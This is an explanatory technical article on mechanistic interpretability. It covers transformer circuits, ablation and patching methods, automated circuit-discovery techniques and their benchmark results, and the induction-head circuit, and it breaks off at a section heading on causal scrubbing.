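# From transformer circuits to high-level causal models of model behaviour

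## What are a circuit and a high-level causal model?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text and scores every possible next word. Anyone with the network's weights can record each number it computes, but the record for a single sentence is too long to explain anything by itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to turn such records into explanations people can follow. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A high-level causal model is a short algorithm, with a few named variables, that they propose as a description of what the network does when it shows that behaviour.

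*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense the causal facts about a network are already known, since its weights and activation functions account for every output. People still lack a simplification that they can understand and that is faithful to those details. The paper also warns against "just-so" stories, which are plausible algorithms with no connection to the network's internal workings.

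This section uses one example sentence throughout. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like this. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

### The parts of a transformer

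The network splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream at that position. Each layer then contains several attention heads and one MLP layer (both explained below). These components compute something from the current value of the stream and add the result back to it, so the stream is a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, its value after *L* layers is

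$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting value and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. The attention term is itself a sum with one entry per head, and GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a component can pick up what another component wrote many layers earlier, provided nothing in between has cancelled it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can change one of them and leave the others at that layer alone, which is the basis of nearly every experiment on circuits.

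Attention heads move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work separates into two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and produces weights that add up to one. These weights determine where the head takes its information from. The OV part ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. In the example, a head at the final word "to" might put most of its weight on "Mary" (QK) and then add a vector that raises the score of the word "Mary" (OV). A head whose OV part copies names correctly will still raise the score of "John" if earlier components cause its QK part to put most of the weight on "John".

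A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back to the original size. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a rough distinction between attention heads, which route and combine information across positions, and MLP layers, which often transform it or retrieve facts. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLP layers and mostly left them out of the small models they analysed.

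After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula (the softmax) turns logits into probabilities. For the IOI task, the usual measure is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

This number is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%, since many other words could follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference leaves out those other words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, recommends it over the raw probability of one token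 for a similar reason, which is that the measure should isolate the behaviour under study. However, if a change to the network lowers the scores of both names equally, the logit difference stays the same, even if the model no longer predicts a name at all.

### Circuits as subgraphs

A transformer can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph, together with the claim that it is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), most work uses attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes, though some studies use whole layers, single neurons or learned directions in the activations. Wang and colleagues treated a head at one token position as a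 node, so a head may belong to the circuit at the word "to" but not at "store".

The full network trivially reproduces its own behaviour, so a circuit claim only has content if the subgraph is small. A small subgraph cannot simply run by itself, though, because its components take their input from a stream to which everything else also contributes. Researchers therefore run the whole network and substitute some other value for the output of each component outside the circuit. Faithfulness is the degree to which the result still matches the full model. Miller and colleagues write the circuit's output as

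$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

where *M* is the model, *x* the prompt, *C* the circuit, *a* any activation outside it and *ã* the substitute. The symbol *do*, which comes from the theory of causal inference, means that the experimenter sets the value by force. Whether researchers search for circuits by hand or with an algorithm, they depend on this same operation, and its outcome depends on the choice of *ã*.

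### What a replacement removes and what it leaves

Suppose a head writes a vector at the last position of the example sentence, encoding both that the next word is a name and that the name is Mary. The first piece of information is the same for every IOI sentence, while the second varies between sentences. Ablation replaces the head's output to remove information, and its common forms treat these two pieces differently.

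Zero ablation sets the output to zero and removes both. But zero has no special meaning in the network, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues suspected this and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent and how specific circuits are, still uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

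Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes the information that the next word is "Mary" but keeps the information that it is a name. The choice of reference prompts matters because every IOI sentence repeats one of its names, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name was repeated, which helps solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" (the example is from Miller and colleagues). They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

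Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. This keeps the information the two prompts share, but replaces information specific to the original prompt with information specific to the other. The head's output now encodes the name Gary, whereas a mean-ablated head's output would encode no particular name. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the removal of the original information deletion and the insertion of the other information spoofing. Spoofing can make the network process the sentence as if it were a different one, or give it a mixture of conflicting information that did not occur in training.

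To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so they attribute any additional damage under zero, mean or resampling ablation to spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. The best constant cannot do worse than the alternatives, but the size of the gaps suggests that much of the performance lost when a component is ablated may have little to do with what the component contributes.

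Activation patching uses the same substitution with a deliberately chosen counterfactual input, a second prompt that differs from the first in a particular respect. The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the first prompt, overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and measures the logit difference. Suppose the second prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose right answer is "John". If patching a head turns the logit difference from positive to negative, the head carries information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method detects only this kind of information. Patching a component that only signals "the next word is a name" has no effect, even if the component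 is essential, because it behaves identically on both prompts.

The choice of counterfactual input therefore determines what an experiment can detect. The table below adapts several of Heimersheim and Nanda's variants to the example sentence, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the second prompt | Right answer | What differs from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, John, John | Alice | The name of the right answer |
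| John, Mary, Mary | John | The name of the right answer, but not its place in the sentence |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Both the name and the place of the right answer |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the names and whether one occurs twice, but not the grammar |

An experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, running the model on the counterfactual input and inserting activations from the original prompt to see which are enough to restore the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the two directions can identify different components.

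### Causal models

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each may take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example with three variables beyond the inputs. The task is to add three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two before it brings in the third:

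- *S*₁ = *x* + *y*
- *w* = *z*
- *S*₂ = *S*₁ + *w*, which is the output

For the inputs (1, 2, 3), *S*₁ is 3, *w* is 3 and the output is 6. For the inputs (4, 5, 6), *S*₁ is 9. If an experimenter intervenes on the first case by setting *S*₁ to 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. No ordinary run has *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *S*₁ = 9. An intervention can create combinations that no change of input can, which is why a causal model makes stronger predictions than a table of inputs and outputs. An algorithm that adds *y* and *z* first would give the same sums for every input, but it has no variable that holds *x* + *y*, so it does not make this prediction.

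We can model the completion of the Mary and John sentence in the same form. One variable holds the list of names, a second holds the name that occurs twice, and a third holds the answer, which is the other name on the list. If we force the second variable to be "Mary", the answer should change to "John".

A neural network is also a causal model under this definition, but a very large one, with its activations as the variables. To connect it with the small model, researchers propose an alignment, which is a mapping between the small model's variables and sets of the network's activations. If a set of activations carries *S*₁, then patching it from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network output 12 as well.

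### Where the network computes a behaviour, and by what algorithm

A circuit is a claim about which components produce a behaviour and how they are connected, whereas a high-level causal model is a claim about which variables the computation uses and which rules it follows. Papers often present the two together, and readers can easily take evidence for the circuit as evidence for the causal model.

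Heimersheim and Nanda discuss an imaginary network in which experiments can identify the circuit without identifying the high-level causal model. Components A and B feed into component C, and only C affects the output. Suppose that A and B are both active on every prompt where the behaviour occurs and both inactive on every counterfactual input. Ablating everything except A, B and C preserves the behaviour, and ablating A and B together removes it, so the circuit is correct. But C might respond when A *and* B are active, or when A *or* B is active. These experiments fit both rules, because the rules only disagree when one component is active and the other is not. Patching A alone from a counterfactual input would distinguish them, since the behaviour breaks under the "and" rule and survives under the "or" rule. However, if the "or" rule is correct, someone who ran only this last experiment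 could wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

In language, the rival accounts tend to be subtler. Suppose researchers have correctly located a component that carries a signal about the giver in the Mary and John sentence and prevents the giver's name from becoming the answer. The signal could be a name ("rule out John") or a position ("rule out the second name mentioned"). The researchers patch the component from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The signal is now either "rule out Mary" or "rule out the first name mentioned". Mary is the first name mentioned, so both accounts predict that the answer changes to "John". If it does, the experiment confirms the location but does not show which account is true.

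A different counterfactual input distinguishes the two accounts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is still John, but his name now comes first. After patching from this prompt into the original sentence, the first account predicts "Mary" as before, and the second predicts "John". *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a patch may restore the measured score without restoring the variable the researcher had in mind. Testing the model on more ordinary sentences would not have exposed a mistake, because in those sentences ruling out John and ruling out whichever place John occupies always lead to the same answer.

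## How are circuits found?

Even GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to search by trial and error. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in the model's graph (the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the logits) and about 32,000 edges, with a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Any subset of those edges is a possible circuit. Researchers therefore either estimate how much each edge matters and keep the most important ones, or use an optimiser to choose a whole set of edges together.

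### Tracing the output back by hand

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with a technique they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching can show that a head affects the answer, but not whether it does so directly or by changing the behaviour of a later head. Path patching tests one connection at a time, from a sending head to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a counterfactual input with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
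2. Choose a receiver, which can be the logits or one input of a later head, such as its query.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the receiver the sending head's output from the counterfactual input. The change can travel through the residual stream and the MLP layers, while the other attention heads on the way keep their original outputs.
4. Compute everything after the receiver as usual and measure the logit difference.

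With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to "Mary" and copy the name. To find out why they attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues made their queries the next receiver and found four earlier heads that influence them. Further rounds of patching brought the circuit to 26 heads.

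This procedure requires judgement at every round. The team did not trace the values of the three copying heads, which seemed only to copy the input, or their keys, which probably held little information about the task. Such choices save a lot of work, but they can leave a path undiscovered, and researchers have to make them again for each new behaviour.

### Pruning one edge at a time

Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, replaces those choices with a fixed rule. It starts from the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the counterfactual input and checks how much the model's output changes. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge, so a smaller τ gives a larger circuit.

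ACDC tests each edge in the network left after its earlier removals. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other makes up for the loss, and then keeps the other, because nothing is left to replace it. This result is reasonable, but which edge ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests them.

The main drawback of ACDC is that every test requires a run of the model. Khadka tried three thresholds on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small and took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.9, where faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's whole next-word distribution matches the model's. For IOI, ACDC returned 211 edges after 11,918 runs. For naming a country's capital, no threshold gave a faithfulness above 0.72. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*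 (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds that ACDC often takes hours and misses some of the heads in circuits that people found by hand.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces the thousands of runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the full change between two prompts gives an estimate of what patching would do. The version for edges is edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, write the estimate for an edge from component *u* to component *v* as

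$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of *u* on the original and counterfactual inputs, $a_v$ is the input of *v*, and *m* is the logit difference. A positive result means that patching the edge should lower the logit difference. Because one gradient computation covers all edges, the number of runs stays the same however many edges the network has.

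Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual input. If the logit difference rises by 1.5 for each unit, the gradient is 1.5 and EAP correctly predicts a drop of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The estimate fails when the slope at 2 differs from the slope between 2 and 0. For example, the receiving component may respond strongly up to 1 and then level off. The gradient at 2 is then zero, so EAP gives the edge no importance, although patching it would lower the logit difference by 3. A component that responds only above some level causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Hsu and colleagues list among EAP's known weaknesses that it can overestimate an edge's importance and that it performs poorly where the gradient is zero.

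EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. The last column below uses five points in the same example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.

| How the logit difference responds to the edge | True drop | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1.5 per unit throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rises by 3 per unit up to 1, then stays flat | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
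| Stays flat up to 1.5, then rises by 4 per unit | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

Using more points would make the estimates more accurate but require more computation. Mueller and colleagues used five points and tested two variants. EAP-IG-inputs mixes the two prompts only at the input embeddings and lets the network compute the rest. EAP-IG-activations mixes the activations at each layer in turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

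Hsu and colleagues split each activation into a part that stems from a chosen component and a remainder, then carry both parts through the network with algebraic rules, without patching or gradients. On three behaviours with hand-made circuits, the method ranked a head from the circuit above a head outside it about 97% of the time, and it ran in seconds. The rules involve some choices, such as how to divide a layer's constant bias term, which comes from neither part. The method divides it between the two parts in proportion to their size.

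### Learning a mask

A mask gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. An edge at 1 carries its normal value, and an edge at 0 carries a replacement, usually its value on the counterfactual input. Edges in between carry a mixture of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to minimise a loss that penalises both departures from the full model's output and the number of edges kept. After training, the edges with high values form the circuit. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, works this way.

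Another method is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson. It maintains an estimated probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. During training, it draws an edge's mask from the whole range between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise sets it to 0 or 1. Intermediate values make up 25% of draws when θ is 0.5 but only 9% when θ is 0.9, so they are most common for the edges whose status is least certain.

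Masks have the advantage of testing whether each edge is needed while other edges are also missing. But the penalty on circuit size needs careful tuning, and each setting produces a circuit of roughly one size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. At each training step, the method draws a random number *k* and shifts the masks so that they add up to *k*. A single training run then ranks the components, and a researcher can use the ranking to extract a circuit of any size.

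### Comparing circuits of every size

To compare methods, Mueller and colleagues use a normalised form of faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m(N)* is the logit difference of the full network, *m(C)* that of the circuit, and *m(∅)* that of the network with every component ablated. Suppose these are 3.5, 2.9 and 0.5. The circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 difference between the full and fully ablated networks, so *f* is 0.8. If the circuit leaves out heads that lower the logit difference, such as 10.7 and 11.10, *m(C)* might rise to 4.1, and *f* would be 1.2.

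A method that scores edges produces a whole series of circuits, depending on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve by two areas, where *k* is the proportion of edges in the circuit:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

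The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. The best score is 0, and a circuit is penalized equally for outperforming the full model or falling short of it by the same amount. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, recommends CMD when the aim is to explain the full algorithm. CMD is therefore more relevant for building a causal model on a circuit, since the heads that oppose the right answer are part of what the network does.

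CPR and CMD also call for different selections of edges. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD they keep those with the largest absolute scores. With these selections, exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small gave a CPR of 2.30 and a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on IOI.

Both areas give little weight to small circuits, because a step from 1% to 2% of the edges counts the same as a step from 50% to 51%. Randomly chosen edges recover almost nothing at half the network and everything at 100%, which gives a CMD of about 0.75. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% onwards would still have a CMD of about 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 2% is around 640 edges, three times the size of the IOI circuit that ACDC found in Khadka's experiments.

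### What the benchmark found

The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuit for natural behaviours like these. InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues, addresses this by providing transformers trained to implement a circuit that the researchers chose in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this type for IOI and tested how well each method's scores separate the edges in the model's circuit from the other edges. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

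| Method | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD on IOI, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best overall across the benchmark, and on IOI its CMD was close to perfect in all four models. Results were weaker on harder tasks. On the more difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.22 and plain EAP 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Methods that choose whole nodes did badly, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to circuit size, since including a node adds all its outgoing edges.

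The methods did less well when tested against the known circuit, where the best AUROC was 0.81. A good CMD on GPT-2 small did not predict a good AUROC. EAP with mean ablation recovered the known edges better than EAP-IG-inputs, although its CMD was almost ten times as high. This may be partly because the benchmark computes CMD by ablating with counterfactual inputs, which favours methods that use the same inputs to find the circuit. These results cover one model on one task, and a circuit that researchers trained into a network may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the method with the best CMD has found the right edges.

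### Edges whose effects depend on each other

Exact patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5 and the known circuit, which is surprising because it measures what EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it patches each edge on its own, which might not predict what happens when many edges are missing together.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary network, both inputs to an "or" rule score zero, so a researcher who keeps only high-scoring edges will discard both, whereas ACDC would have kept one. Both inputs to an "and" rule get full credit for the same effect.

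When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in the IOI circuit that normally copy "Mary", backup heads took over the job. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the scores. Under ordinary patching, the backups scored 0.74 and the main copying heads only 0.14, because the backups made up for most of the loss when a main head was missing. When the team held various later components at their original values during patching, so that they could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

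Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets of heads have the largest joint effect, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Its average gain over exact patching of single heads was small. With JuntaLearner on its default settings, both methods scored 0.59 on faithfulness over fifteen combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits. Exact patching dropped to 0.50 when the ranking ignored whether a head helped or hurt, so the direction of the effect mattered more than the interactions. Holding later components fixed, which corrected the ranking in the IOI example, lowered JuntaLearner's scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B. Interactions can clearly distort the scores of particular heads, but these results suggest that they don't usually ruin the overall ranking.

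### Newer results and learned search

In October 2025, an entry to the BlackboxNLP competition, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), claimed first place on the benchmark's leaderboard for both CPR and CMD. It combined several variants of EAP with edge pruning that started from EAP-IG scores. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution had taken first place, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

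That figure is a CPR of 5.6, which means that the circuits far overshoot the full model. Arora and colleagues point out that very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. To compare Matryoshka with their own method, JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated Matryoshka's published circuits on CMD over twelve combinations of model and task. Their totals give a mean CMD of about 0.92 for Matryoshka, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. The random circuits in the original benchmark scored between 0.68 and 0.75, although they consisted of edges and Matryoshka's consist of whole components. Matryoshka's circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's, but the leading CPR entry is a poor guide to which method best reproduces the full model's behaviour.

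All these methods have to be run from scratch for every new behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single reusable policy. The policy takes the graph and the current faithfulness as input, and at each step it removes a batch of edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. It is rewarded for each edge it removes and penalised heavily if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained it on variants of three behaviours in GPT-2 small and then applied it to seven others without further training. It reached a faithfulness above 0.8 on each of the seven, by the same measure he used for ACDC.

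However, the policy's circuits are larger than necessary. Even after brief extra training on each new behaviour, they were larger than ACDC's on nine of the ten behaviours compared. For IOI, one of the training behaviours, the policy kept 1,123 edges and ACDC kept 211. The policy used about 2,500 runs of the model, compared with almost 12,000 for ACDC, but training it had already taken about 600,000 runs.

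The method also depends on EAP-IG, which first reduces the 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. The policy does more than follow this ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone, and removing them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. But the policy cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG has discarded. For this reason Khadka left out induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction has one of the best-studied circuits, but in GPT-2 small a faithful version became possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges.

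## What algorithm does the induction circuit carry out?

If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, language models tend to predict B. This is the simplest form of induction, written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues identified a circuit that does this in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The circuit has only two kinds of attention head, so it is simple enough to follow one token at a time.

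### Two heads and a shifted key

In the sequence "lamp river seven cloud lamp river", the words are arbitrary, so the only reason to predict "seven" next is that it followed "river" earlier. Here A is "river" and B is "seven".

The first layer contains a previous-token head. From every position, it attends to the position just before and adds a vector that encodes the token it finds there. After the first layer, the residual stream therefore holds information about two tokens at each position:

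| Position | Token | Preceding token, added by the first head | Same as the current token, "river"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | No |
| 2 | river | lamp | No |
| 3 | seven | river | Yes |
| 4 | cloud | seven | No |
| 5 | lamp | cloud | No |
| 6 | river | lamp | No |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 6, its query encodes "river". Its key at each position encodes the preceding token, so the query matches position 3. It does not match position 2, where the word is "river", because the key there encodes "lamp". The head puts most of its weight on position 3, and its OV part copies "seven" and raises that word's score. Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no match, induction heads attend to the first token of the text and do almost nothing.

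The previous-token head affects the keys through the residual stream. Let $e(t_j)$ be the starting vector for the token at position *j*. Leaving out rescaling and the other heads, the stream at that position after the first layer is

$$x_j = e(t_j) + W^{\mathrm{prev}}_{OV}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $W^{\mathrm{prev}}_{OV}$ is the OV part of the previous-token head. The induction head computes its key as $W_K x_j$. If $W_K$ picks up mainly the second term, the attention score from the current position *i* to position *j* is roughly

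$$s_{ij} \approx \big(W_Q\, e(t_i)\big)^{\top} W_K W^{\mathrm{prev}}_{OV}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

The attention score for position *j* compares the current token with the token before *j*, not the token at *j* itself, and is high when the two match. Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. A one-layer transformer has no earlier head, so its keys cannot encode which token came before.

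### From the heads to a causal model

As pseudo-code, the algorithm is:

```
for each position j after the first:
    prev[j] = token[j-1]              # previous-token head

n = current position
find p such that prev[p] == token[n]  # induction head, QK part
if p exists:
    raise the score of token[p]       # induction head, OV part
```

The corresponding causal model needs only two variables besides the input:

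- *P*, the matched position, is the position whose preceding token equals the current token.
- *C*, the copied token, is the token at position *P*. The output is a higher score for *C*.

A natural alignment pairs *P* with the induction head's attention pattern at the current position and *C* with the head's output there. In the example, *P* is 3 and *C* is "seven". If an experimenter forces the head to attend to position 4, the causal model predicts "cloud". If the experimenter replaces the head's output with one that encodes "lamp", the causal model predicts "lamp" regardless of where the head attended.

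This model doesn't cover the case where "river" has occurred twice before, followed by a different word each time. There are then two candidates for *P*, and the algorithm needs an extra rule to choose between them, whereas an attention head can divide its weight between both.

The same two variables also fit a different circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence in GPT-2 of a mechanism it calls pointer arithmetic. At position 6, an earlier head attends to the previous "river" and copies its position, 2, into the stream. The induction head then shifts this number forward by one in its query and attends to position 3. *P* and *C* take the same values in both circuits, so intervening on them cannot distinguish the two. Ablating the earlier head's output can, because doing so at position 3 should disrupt the circuit with shifted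 keys, while doing so at position 6 should disrupt pointer arithmetic.

### Early evidence from weights, training and ablation

Elhage and colleagues first tested their account on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although nothing in ordinary text resembles such a sequence. They then examined the weights. If their account is correct, the OV part should make a token raise its own score, and the QK part should make a token match itself. They summarised both properties with the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices, which should be mostly positive, and all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. Positive eigenvalues only show that a matrix copies on average, so it may still make some tokens lower their own scores.

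The team later found a bug in their measure of how strongly heads in the two layers interact. The corrected measure still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Reading the weights in this way becomes much harder in models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. An induction head must meet two criteria, which correspond to *P* and *C*:

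- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The score is the average share of its attention that goes there.
- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. In models with more than 16 layers, the team found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its score.

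Olsson and colleagues used these scores to investigate whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is when a model uses earlier text to make better predictions without changing its weights. They measured it as the model's loss on the 50th token minus its loss on the 500th, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

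In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, which the team called a phase change. One-layer models showed no such jump and did not form induction heads.

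The mistakes that appeared during the phase change also fit the algorithm. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position:

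$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The change gives every head the shifted keys that normally require a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they do without the change. This is good evidence that shifted keys are enough to produce the phase change, but it does not rule out other mechanisms in larger models.

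The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the team removed the induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
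| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zero-ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so general damage from zero ablation cannot easily explain the result.

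In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) mathematically analysed how a modified transformer trains on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and in their experiments only three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context should roughly quadruple that time.

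### Causal scrubbing

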